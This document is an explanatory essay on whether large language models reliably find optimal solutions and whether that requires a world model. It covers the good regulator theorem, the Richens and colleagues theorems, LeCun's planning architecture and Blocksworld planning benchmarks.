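# Whether large language models reliably find optimal solutions, and whether that requires a world model

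## The best answer, the plausible answer and the case for world models

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict how the text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. People now use these models for problems where some answers are better than others, such as planning a delivery route or speeding up a computer program. An answer to such a problem can look sensible and break no rules but still be worse than the best one available.

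Researchers have measured in many ways how reliably language models find the best answer. There is also a well-known argument that they *cannot* find it reliably. Picking the best of several options requires working out what each would lead to, and the argument is that a system trained to continue text has no part that does this. Researchers call such a part a world model.

### How a language model produces an answer

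The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes as

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

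where each x is a token and the bar means "given". The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling is the main reason why the same question can bring different answers.

Choosing the most likely token at each step does not even guarantee the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each full answer that starts with A has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full answer has probability 0.36. Choosing the most likely token first selects A, which rules out the most likely answer.

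Pretraining, or training on existing text, only adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Developers of current models then add reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a grader (such as a program that runs the code, or a second network that imitates human ratings) scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. The common description of these models as machines for producing likely text is therefore true of pretraining but needs qualifying after reinforcement learning, because what is likely then depends partly on which answers the grader scored highly.

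Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. They generate both the trace and the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a trace that lists four options with their costs changes the probabilities for the answer that follows.

### Why the likeliest answer need not be the best

Suppose a courier in a town with a square grid of streets wants the shortest route from the depot to a corner three blocks east and three blocks north. The shortest routes go only east or north and take six blocks, and there are 20 of them. Most local drivers, however, take an eight-block route that goes one block west to the main road, three blocks north along it and four blocks back east. For a model that learned the town from those drivers' written directions, the eight-block route is the *plausible answer*, the one it rates as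 likely given its training. By the standard of pretraining, this answer is fine because it matches the directions drivers usually give.

Roboticists meet the same difficulty in behaviour cloning, where they train a robot to copy demonstrated actions. Zhu points out that the method optimises agreement with the demonstrations, so its results depend heavily on their quality, and it has no explicit mechanism for improving on them. Reinforcement learning can do better, provided the grader counts the blocks in the courier's route. If the grader only checks whether the courier arrived, both routes get full marks and training does not favour the shorter one.

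In optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with finding best solutions, a *feasible* solution is one that breaks none of the problem's rules. An *optimal* solution is a feasible one that no other feasible solution beats on the stated objective. There can be several, as there are here. The *optimality gap* is how much worse a solution is than the optimum, as a share of the optimum's value. For the main-road route it is (8 − 6) / 6, or about 33%, and it is the same for a valid 8-step plan for a job that needs only 6 steps. The gap is undefined for a route down a closed street, because that route is not feasible. Which solution is optimal also depends on the objective, so if the courier wanted the *fastest* route, the drivers on the main road may have been right.

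Finding an optimum once, finding it reliably and proving that it is optimal are different achievements. A model that returns a six-block route in one attempt out of five has found an optimum, but anyone who asks it once will probably get a worse route. To find the optimum reliably, it has to return an optimal route nearly every time, across different towns, without help from someone who already knows which attempt was the good one. Proving that a route is optimal requires an argument that covers every possible route. The courier's destination is three blocks east and three blocks north, and each block driven covers at most one of those six, so no route can be shorter than six blocks. In harder problems the proof can take far more work than finding the solution, and a model could return the optimum every time without ever proving it.

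### Convergent thinking, and what its tests measure

Psychologists have long distinguished generating options from choosing among them. The distinction goes back to J. P. Guilford, and Arthur Cropley later developed it in terms of variation and evaluation. *Divergent thinking is linked with convergent thinking; implications for models of creativity* (Rawlings, Chetwynd-Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes *divergent thinking* as generating many novel ideas in an open-ended way, and *convergent thinking* as evaluating candidates to identify the correct or optimal one.

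The usual test of divergent thinking is the Alternate Uses Task, which has no correct answer and asks people to list as many uses as they can for an object such as a brick or a newspaper. For convergent thinking, psychologists often use the Remote Associations Test, which presents three words and asks for a fourth that goes with each of them. For example, *cheese* goes with cottage, Swiss and cake. Rawlings and colleagues gave both tests to 137 students at Durham University and found that people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. Earlier studies had disagreed about this.

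A high score on questions with a single correct answer, such as those in the Remote Associations Test, is only indirect evidence that a person or a language model is capable of *convergent reasoning*, which here means narrowing a set of possible answers to the single best one by evaluating them. Someone can arrive at *cheese* by association, without comparing anything. The courier's problem has endlessly many acceptable answers, since a driver can always add a detour, and the task is to tell better ones from worse.

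### What counts as a world model

A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an agent's action. Zhu defines it formally, for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, as a probability distribution over the next observation given the history and the current action. A *policy* is a rule that maps situations, and sometimes goals, to actions. A *state representation* is an internal encoding of the current state.

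For the courier, "two blocks east and one block north of the depot" is a state representation, and "turn north here" comes from a policy. Only the prediction "if I go north from here, I will be two blocks east and two blocks north" requires a world model. As Zhu notes, an encoding of the present does not by itself specify how the environment evolves. Finding a map of the streets inside a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the network has a world model.

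A system that has only watched other people act can learn what usually happens next, but its forecasts average over whatever actions those people took. Zhu observes that this limits their use for planning. After a month of watching the depot, for example, an observer could predict very well that the next car will go west to the main road, but might still have no idea what would happen to a car that turned east.

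Some people use the term more broadly. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's startup World Labs, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. It divides the term's uses into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. A simulator fits the definition above, and a renderer that responds to a user's actions loosely fits it too, but a planner may be only a policy. Zhu also starts from a broad definition, one that would include a learned representation of an environment's structure or state.

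*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives before acting. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if they had learned only a sequence of turns.

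One place a language model might keep a world model is its weights. Zhu explains that if a text alternates between observations and actions, ordinary next-token training on it teaches the model which action tends to follow a situation (a policy) and which observation tends to follow an action (a world model). But Zhu warns that a model that produces plausible sequences may not accurately predict what actions do, particularly for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

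Another candidate is the reasoning trace, where a model can write down the courier's position after each turn and work out the next position from the last. The predictor can also be an outside program, such as a route planner or a physics simulator, or a second language model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to predict how proposed research experiments will turn out. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts both internal and external representations as world models, and argues that outside memory, search and checking can compensate for weaknesses in the model that proposes the actions. So the answer may differ between a bare network and the same network with a route planner attached.

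### The world-model argument

With these terms in place, the argument against relying on language models for the best answer has four steps:

1. Reliably choosing the best option requires comparing options by their outcomes.
2. Comparing outcomes requires a model that predicts them.
3. Language models lack an adequate model of this kind.
4. So language models return plausible answers, and no one can rely on them for the best one.

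Premise 1 is about *reliable* choice, so a lucky success does not refute it. The argument also depends heavily on what "adequate" means in premise 3. A rough predictor can rank two options correctly when they are far apart and get them wrong when they are close, and errors about situations the agent will meet do more harm than larger errors elsewhere. Unless someone specifies beforehand how accurate the predictor has to be, and about what, almost any failure will seem to confirm premise 3 and almost any success can be explained away.

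The argument also treats prediction as only one requirement for choosing well. A model must score the predicted outcomes and search through the options too. A model that returns the eight-block route might have predicted every turn correctly but never considered the shorter routes. Bad answers are therefore weak evidence for premise 3 until someone rules out the other explanations.

The usual case for premise 3 starts from how developers train these models. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) attributes many failures of language models in planning and in tracking changing states to their training objective, because next-token prediction models the observations, while planning requires a model of the hidden process that generates them. The paper warns against reading its experiments as a general verdict on language models versus world models. It also reports extracting a simulator from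 text, which suggests that language contains the information about the hidden process and that a learner could recover it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati relies mainly on planning tests for his related conclusion that language models cannot plan by themselves.

*WMLLM* (2026) counts against premise 3. It surveys methods that train language models to predict the effects of actions, and concludes that the models can function as world models when they get suitable training signals or supporting software. If that is right, premise 3 only reflects how people trained a particular model, and the next round of training could make it false.

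### LeCun's version

The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, who received the Turing Award in 2018 and was chief AI scientist at Meta for years. He left in 2025 to build world models at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which he started in Paris. According to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), LeCun thinks "world model" is becoming a buzzword, and uses it to mean something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

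LeCun set out the position in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which proposes a design for a machine that plans. His slides from that April (LeCun, 2022) show the main parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes how bad a state is (its "discomfort"), and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions.

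The machine can run in two ways. In Mode 1, a policy turns the perceived state directly into an action. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model computes the states that would follow, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost of those states as far as it can, and the machine carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* compares this approach to classical optimal control. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* links the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast and slow thinking.

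Premises 1 and 2 are roughly a verbal description of Mode 2. On premise 3, *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to LeCun the strong view that models which generate text token by token lack world models *in principle*, and describes the question as contested.

LeCun restated the argument in a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that a system that acts, in the physical world or the digital one, "has to have the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions". Otherwise, LeCun asked, how could anyone make sure that it will act safely or accomplish the task? His question concerns feasible and safe action, so applying it to *optimal* action extends the argument, though naturally.

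LeCun also conceded in the speech that next-word prediction excels at coding and mathematics. He said this is because such tasks involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that at the same event he accepted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said its weakness is in physical cause and effect, where robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do.

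But coding and mathematics are full of problems in which some answers beat others. If language models come to choose well there, then either they have adequate predictors for those subjects, in which case premise 3 is too broad, or they manage without predictors, in which case premise 2 is false. (Excelling at a task is still not the same as reliably finding the optimum, so the concession does not settle the matter.)

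### What could take the place of prediction

Premise 2 is true only if outcomes can't be compared without prediction, but there are at least four other ways to arrive at the best option.

The simplest is a memorised rule. "Never go west or south" gives the courier a shortest route every time on an open grid, without any forecasting. The rule fails when roadworks close both the northbound and the eastbound street at some corner and the courier reaches that corner by following it.

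A trained policy is a more flexible substitute. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that brought rewards, without building an explicit predictor. The agent still compares actions by their outcomes, but it does so during training and uses real outcomes instead of predicted ones. Prediction can also be used only during training. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robot-control system that learned to predict future video frames alongside its actions and performed competitively when it later produced actions without predicting any frames. LeCun's own design allows something similar, since a Mode 1 policy can learn to imitate the action sequences that Mode 2 found.

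A proof, such as the six-block argument, can show which option is best without anyone simulating each alternative. An agent can also sometimes try the actions and compare the results, as a programmer does by timing two programs to find the faster one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a general objection to internal models on the idea that the world can serve as its own model. But trying things out works only where trials take few resources and the agent can undo them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that prediction matters most when actions are irreversible.

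A defender of premise 2 can answer at least some of this. They could argue that a policy that works in one town may be just a rule, but one that found the shortest route in *every* town, roadworks included, would have to contain the street plan and the effects of each turn in some form, even if nobody had put them there deliberately. Whether this is true is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it.

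## Theorems on whether success requires a world model

The best-known theorem on this question dates from 1970, but its proof supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. A much stronger theorem from 2025 shows that an agent must contain the information found in a world model if it succeeds at enough different multi-step goals, but this result does not extend to single-step choices.

### The good regulator theorem

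Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked whether anyone who controls a complicated system has to model it. They considered a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Suppose traffic is light on half of all days and heavy on the other half, and a courier can leave at 8:40 or 9:00. The trip takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic. Here S is the traffic, R is the departure time and Z is the arrival time.

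Conant and Ashby defined successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the courier leaves at 9:00 every day, half the arrivals fall at 9:20 and half at 9:40, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the courier leaves at 8:40 in heavy traffic and at 9:00 in light traffic, every arrival falls at 9:20 and the entropy is zero.

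To prove the theorem, suppose the courier tosses a coin on heavy days and the two departure times lead to different arrival times. One of those arrival times is at least as common overall as the other. Always choosing the departure that leads to it makes the distribution of arrival times more lopsided, which lowers the entropy. So a regulator that minimises entropy never randomises between actions with different outcomes. It may still randomise between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set this aside as needless complexity. That leaves a regulator that always takes the same action in the same state, and they called such a regulator a model of the system.

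However, "in heavy traffic, leave at 8:40" is only a policy in the previous section's terms. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the mapping could even assign the same action to every state. The definition of success is also odd, because a courier who arrives at exactly 11:00 every day is a perfect regulator even if the customer went out long before.

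Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though these would be unnecessarily complex. They also listed meanings of "model" ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and conceded that with so many meanings it might seem possible to make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They still concluded that making models was now compulsory rather than optional, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

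### Two repairs

The researcher John Wentworth argued in 2021 that the title is misleading. People who hear "model" think of reconstructing a system from limited information, but in the proof, the regulator already has the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Even with that fixed, Wentworth argued, the proof would only show that the regulator *behaves like* one that first works out the state and then acts on it, though it might work quite differently inside.

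In Wentworth's repair, the regulator now sees only evidence about the state, and it tries to get the best outcome on average instead of the most predictable one. The information also arrives in two stages. The second stage determines which problem the regulator has to solve, but it must decide what to remember from the first stage before it sees the second. Suppose the courier hears the roadworks report in the morning, learns the destination only at noon, and has a very small notebook. The notebook only has to hold one route if the destination is the same every day, but if the destination could be anywhere in town, the courier has to write down every closure that might change the best route to any possible destination.

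Wentworth proved that the smallest sufficient memory is then equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states, given the first-stage evidence. If two reports lead to the same distribution, the same actions are best for every destination, so the smallest memory does not distinguish the reports. Wentworth assumes that when two reports lead to different distributions, the best actions differ for at least one destination, so the memory must distinguish them. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which requires a wide range of later problems. The theorem also requires that the regulator be optimal and that its memory hold nothing superfluous.

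Whether such a memory amounts to a world model depends on what the "state" includes. If the state includes which streets connect, the courier's notes contain enough to predict where a turn leads, but if it includes only the van's current position, the notes are a state representation.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) still aimed to cover every good regulator but changed what it means to have a model. In their setup, an agent and its environment each have a state that changes step by step, without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, for example those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some group of joint states lies entirely inside the good set and the pair never leaves that group once it enters.

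Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and senses. When the agent is in internal state x, its "belief" is the list of environment states that can occur together with x, within the group of combined states that the agent and environment never leave. The result also holds for agents that are complex or see only part of their environment.

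Virgo and colleagues point out that a doorstop also meets this definition. It has one internal state, and its single belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable, never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. On their account, the model belongs partly to the observer, and they do not conclude that engineers must start by building one. Because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, it is little help in deciding whether a language model has an adequate world model.

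### Brooks's objection

In the 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Rodney Brooks proposed that the world can serve as its own model. An agent that keeps sensing and acting can respond to what is in front of it, and Brooks held that all intelligent behaviour can emerge this way, without the agent learning an explicit representation of its surroundings.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, explain that when Brooks made his argument, AI researchers commonly designed representations by hand and built them into their systems. Brooks considered these representations ineffective and unnecessary, but Harwood and colleagues note that a successful system could still rely on an *implicit* model that nobody built in. Richens and colleagues think that later model-free agents, which handle a wide range of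 tasks, have largely supported Brooks's view. But they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models, some of it from experiments on the internals of trained networks. The remaining question is whether an agent could be broadly successful without even an implicit model.

### How an agent's choices reveal a model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind answered this question for controlled Markov processes, which are environments with a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′ with some probability P. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they stay the same over time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of the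 probabilities P.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a chain of such subgoals, and the number of subgoals in the chain is its depth n. Alternative chains can be joined with "or". In one example, a maintenance robot has to either complete a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues then assume that the agent has some level of competence, measured by its failure rate δ. An agent has failure rate δ if, for each goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Even an agent with δ = 0 may fail often when the goal is hard.

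The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that the courier's town has a level crossing where the barrier is down with probability P on each visit, and that an observer wants to find P just by watching what the courier chooses to do. The observer sets this goal:

- turn left now, and then find the barrier down *at most* k times in 25 visits to the crossing; or
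- turn right now, and then find it down *more than* k times in 25 visits.

The courier can always drive round and come back, so the only real decision is the first turn, which commits the courier to one of the two options. When k is 0, "more than" is usually the better choice. As the observer raises k, a competent courier eventually switches to "at most". For the best possible courier, the switch happens at the median number of closed barriers, so dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of P.

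If P = 0.3, the chance of at most 6 closed barriers in 25 visits is 34%, and the chance of at most 7 is 51%. An optimal courier therefore switches at k = 7, and the observer estimates P as 7/25 = 0.28. A courier with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Here, that courier could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, giving estimates between 0.24 and 0.32. So even a courier who chooses quite badly reveals P fairly well. The observer can recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent by asking about every state, action and next state in the same way.

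Richens and colleagues proved that the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each visit to the crossing takes two subgoals (arriving and finding the barrier up or down) and the first turn adds one more, so 25 visits make a goal of depth n = 51. Some values show how the bound behaves:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
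| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

By this bound, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 501 has to encode P as accurately as an agent that is optimal to depth 51. In the last row, the event has a probability of 1% and the allowed error is two percentage points, twice the probability, so the theorem does not require the agent to know about the event at all. Richens and colleagues accept this and conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons only need to learn the more common transitions. If an action always or never has a given result, as in most puzzles, P is 1 or 0 and the bound is zero.

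This partially answers Brooks. The courier in the example sees the current state at every step but still needs to know P, because the courier must choose the first turn before ever visiting the crossing. Brooks's view is stronger if the courier can first spend a week at the crossing counting trains. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will have to learn as they go in domains that are too complex to model in advance.

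They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents first learned about the environment by taking between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With questions of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked when the *average* failure rate was low. However, these agents had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure but doesn't show what happens with agents that weren't built to have a model.

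### Choices with only one step

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that only care about what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its choices are consistent with each probability being anything from 0 to 1.

This is because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions. A courier who wants to avoid a closed barrier right now only needs to know that the northern crossing is open more often than the eastern one. That ranking is the same whether the barriers are down 1% and 2% of the time or 98% and 99%. For the proof, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the choices.

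For one-step choices, then, premise 2 of the world-model argument is false as a claim about what is *necessary*, because a list of the best action for each situation and goal is enough. In longer tasks the agent needs more than a ranking, because it has to compare chains of uncertain events, and the comparison depends on how likely each chain is.

The number of steps in a task can depend on what counts as an action. When a language model answers a routing problem, we can treat each turn as an action, which makes the task a long sequence. We can also treat the complete route as a single action and its length as the immediate result. Under the second description, the model could in principle be optimal without encoding the effect of any single turn. It would then need some other way to find the best route for every problem it might meet, and the theorem does not establish whether a network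 of realistic size could have one.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler questions

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can observe everything relevant. Language models often meet neither assumption, because they usually choose tokens by random sampling and their input rarely describes the whole situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

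If an agent randomises, P can be recovered from its choices only when its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever P is. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best agent, but P cannot be inferred from its choices. Below one half, recovery works but is less accurate than for agents that never randomise. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no avoidable failures, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 without randomisation.

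The theorem still holds when states are hidden from the agent, even if they all look alike. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the crossing as often as it needs to. Only the first turn requires knowledge, namely P. But this depends on the goals referring to the true states, which means that an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer to what the agent *observes* and everything looks the same, an optimal agent need not know any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

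In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav deal with hidden states differently. They assume that the observer can reset the agent and its environment, and so can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its *observations*. This setting may be the closer analogy to a language model, since a user can restart a conversation from the same text as often as they like. Resetting only approximately to the intended situation adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples the observer needs.

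Cifuentes also simplified the questions. The original options combine a huge number of sequences, because a barrier can be down 7 times out of 25 in many different orders. Offering a choice between two simple sequences is enough, such as finding the barrier down once or finding it up several times in a row. With P = 0.3, the barrier is up three times in a row with a probability of 34%, so an optimal courier prefers that to finding it down once. Four times in a row has a probability of 24%, so the courier prefers finding it down once. From these two answers alone, the observer can work out that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still contain a world model.

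### How much one optimal policy reveals

All of these agents pursue many goals. Harwood and colleagues asked how much an observer learns about the environment from an agent that is optimal for just one. In their setting, each state has a fixed reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Let n now stand for the number of states in the environment (not the depth of a goal) and m for the number of actions. A policy that picks one action for each state can take mⁿ forms. The observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and treats all possible environments as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues proved that in almost all of them exactly one policy is optimal. They also proved that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into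 an environment that suits another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities down to one part in mⁿ, and the observer gains

log₂(mⁿ) = n · log₂ m bits

This holds for every reward that varies between states, whether the agent sums its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or averages them over unlimited time.

The corners the courier might pass on the way from the depot form a 4-by-4 grid. An optimal policy picks one of four directions at each of the 16 corners, so it carries 16 × 2 = 32 bits about the town. A full world model for an environment of this size consists of 16 × 4 × 15 = 960 independent probabilities, and specifying even one of them exactly could take infinitely many bits. The policy provides about a thirtieth of a bit per probability. It contains the best turn at every corner but almost no information about where the other turns lead.

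Harwood and colleagues' result also covers rewards that count only the next step, provided that the agent could start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem on one-step choices because the two measure different things. An observer who learns that north is better than east at some corner can rule out half of the possible environments, and so gains one bit of information. But the chance of getting through to the north could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

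The figure of n · log₂ m is also a maximum, because there are only mⁿ policies to tell apart. Observers who already know that "north" normally takes a driver north will usually learn less. The phrase "almost all environments" excludes environments in which some transition is impossible. These are infinitely rare under Harwood and colleagues' assumptions, but they include street grids, board games and most planning puzzles. A policy for such a problem can be very simple, such as "never go west or south".

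### What carries over to language models

Richens and colleagues define an agent as anything that maps a history and a goal to an action. The agent could be a language model alone, or a language model together with its reasoning trace and a route planner. In the second case, the theorem applies to the whole combination, and the recovered world model could be in any of its parts.

The theorem also replaces the word "adequate" in premise 3 with a number. A language model that encodes no estimates within the error bound for an environment cannot achieve the corresponding failure rate there. Finding that a language model does achieve that rate refutes premise 3 for that environment, but not for others. For example, success at a text puzzle about stacking blocks requires a model of the puzzle, which may be useless for controlling a robot arm. This would fit with LeCun's view that language models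 do well at code and mathematics and poorly at physical cause and effect.

But a system need not use a world model just because an observer can recover one from its policy. Suppose the policy were an enormous table listing the best first action for every goal. An observer could recover all the transition probabilities by comparing entries, although nothing in the table computes what an action leads to. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. No real network could store such a table, since by Cifuentes's count the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A competent network therefore probably computes its answers from something more compact, but the theorem does not prove this.

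The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with a world model finds optimal solutions. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so a courier who takes the eight-block route on every trip can have a failure rate of zero. This courier must encode the effect of every turn, but still never takes the shortest route. An agent with a perfect model could always find the best action by checking each one, "tractability aside", as Harwood and colleagues remark, but tractability is the main problem for a delivery round with dozens of stops.

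The defender of premise 2 in the previous section imagined a policy that works in every town, but the theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns many goals in one environment with fixed probabilities. Richens and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to a wide range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it. Language models add a complication, because the prompt usually contains the street plan. The network then needs its weights to encode a general method for working out from a plan where each turn leads. That method still fits the definition of a world model, but it is different from knowing the town.

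Finally, applying these results requires measuring how competent an agent is. A benchmark score averages performance over a selection of tasks, while the theorem requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal the observer asks about. The experiments suggest that a good average can be enough, at least for small environments and agents that plan with a model. A poor result is harder to interpret because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly, in which case their procedure would underestimate what it knows. And because δ compares an agent with the best possible one, measuring it requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do.

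## Planning puzzles with a known shortest solution

For many planning puzzles, a formula or a short program gives the length of the shortest solution, so researchers can measure exactly how much longer a language model's solution is. The prompt usually states exactly what every action does, which gives the language model a complete world model of the puzzle in writing. A failure then means that it applied the rules incorrectly or chose poorly among the moves they allow.

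Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only the top block of a tower. It has four actions. *Unstack* lifts a block off another block, *pick-up* lifts one off the table, *put-down* places the held block on the table, and *stack* places it on another block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions, one to lift it and one to release it.

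### Early failures

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested three models on Blocksworld puzzles with at most five blocks. Most of the puzzles had a shortest plan of eight steps or fewer. Each prompt explained the rules and showed one solved example. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, produced a valid plan (one that breaks no rule and reaches the goal) for 41 of 600 puzzles, or 6.8%. In a separate test, the prompt asked for an optimal plan, and the model found one for 35 of 600 puzzles, or 5.8%. An ordinary planning program took about 0.15 seconds per puzzle to find an optimal plan.

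Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one small puzzle each. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody had asked for the shortest one. The models mainly had trouble finding any valid plan. When the researchers swapped the solved example in the prompt for a different one, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, even on puzzles it had solved before. They took this as a sign that the model was matching patterns instead of working from the rules.

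In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalized from such results to argue that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans. Their strongest evidence came from a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 puzzles with the normal names and none with the misleading ones, though the puzzles were otherwise the same. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory.

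Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, since some questions need far more computation than others. This is a good argument about a single token, but a model that writes a reasoning trace can use more tokens on a harder question. They answered that their tests of prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning had found little improvement. However, the models they tested came before the current ones that learn through reinforcement learning to write long traces.

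One proposal pairs the language model with outside verifiers. The model suggests a plan, a checking program lists its errors, and the model tries again. Within 15 rounds, this raised the success rate to 82% in Blocksworld, but only to about 10% in the disguised version. Any plan this method returns is guaranteed to be valid, but not to be the shortest, because the verifiers check plans against the rules and don't search for shorter ones.

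### Valid plans for hard puzzles

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that later models could plan unaided. They generated 45 new puzzles in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, truck deliveries and an elevator carrying passengers. Some Blocksworld puzzles had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and no tools, and the program VAL checked every plan.

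The comparison included *classical planners*, programs that read a formal description of the actions and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 puzzles, and LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solved 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best planner in the comparison solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. The planners had 30 minutes per puzzle on ordinary hardware, and the language models needed far more energy and computing power.

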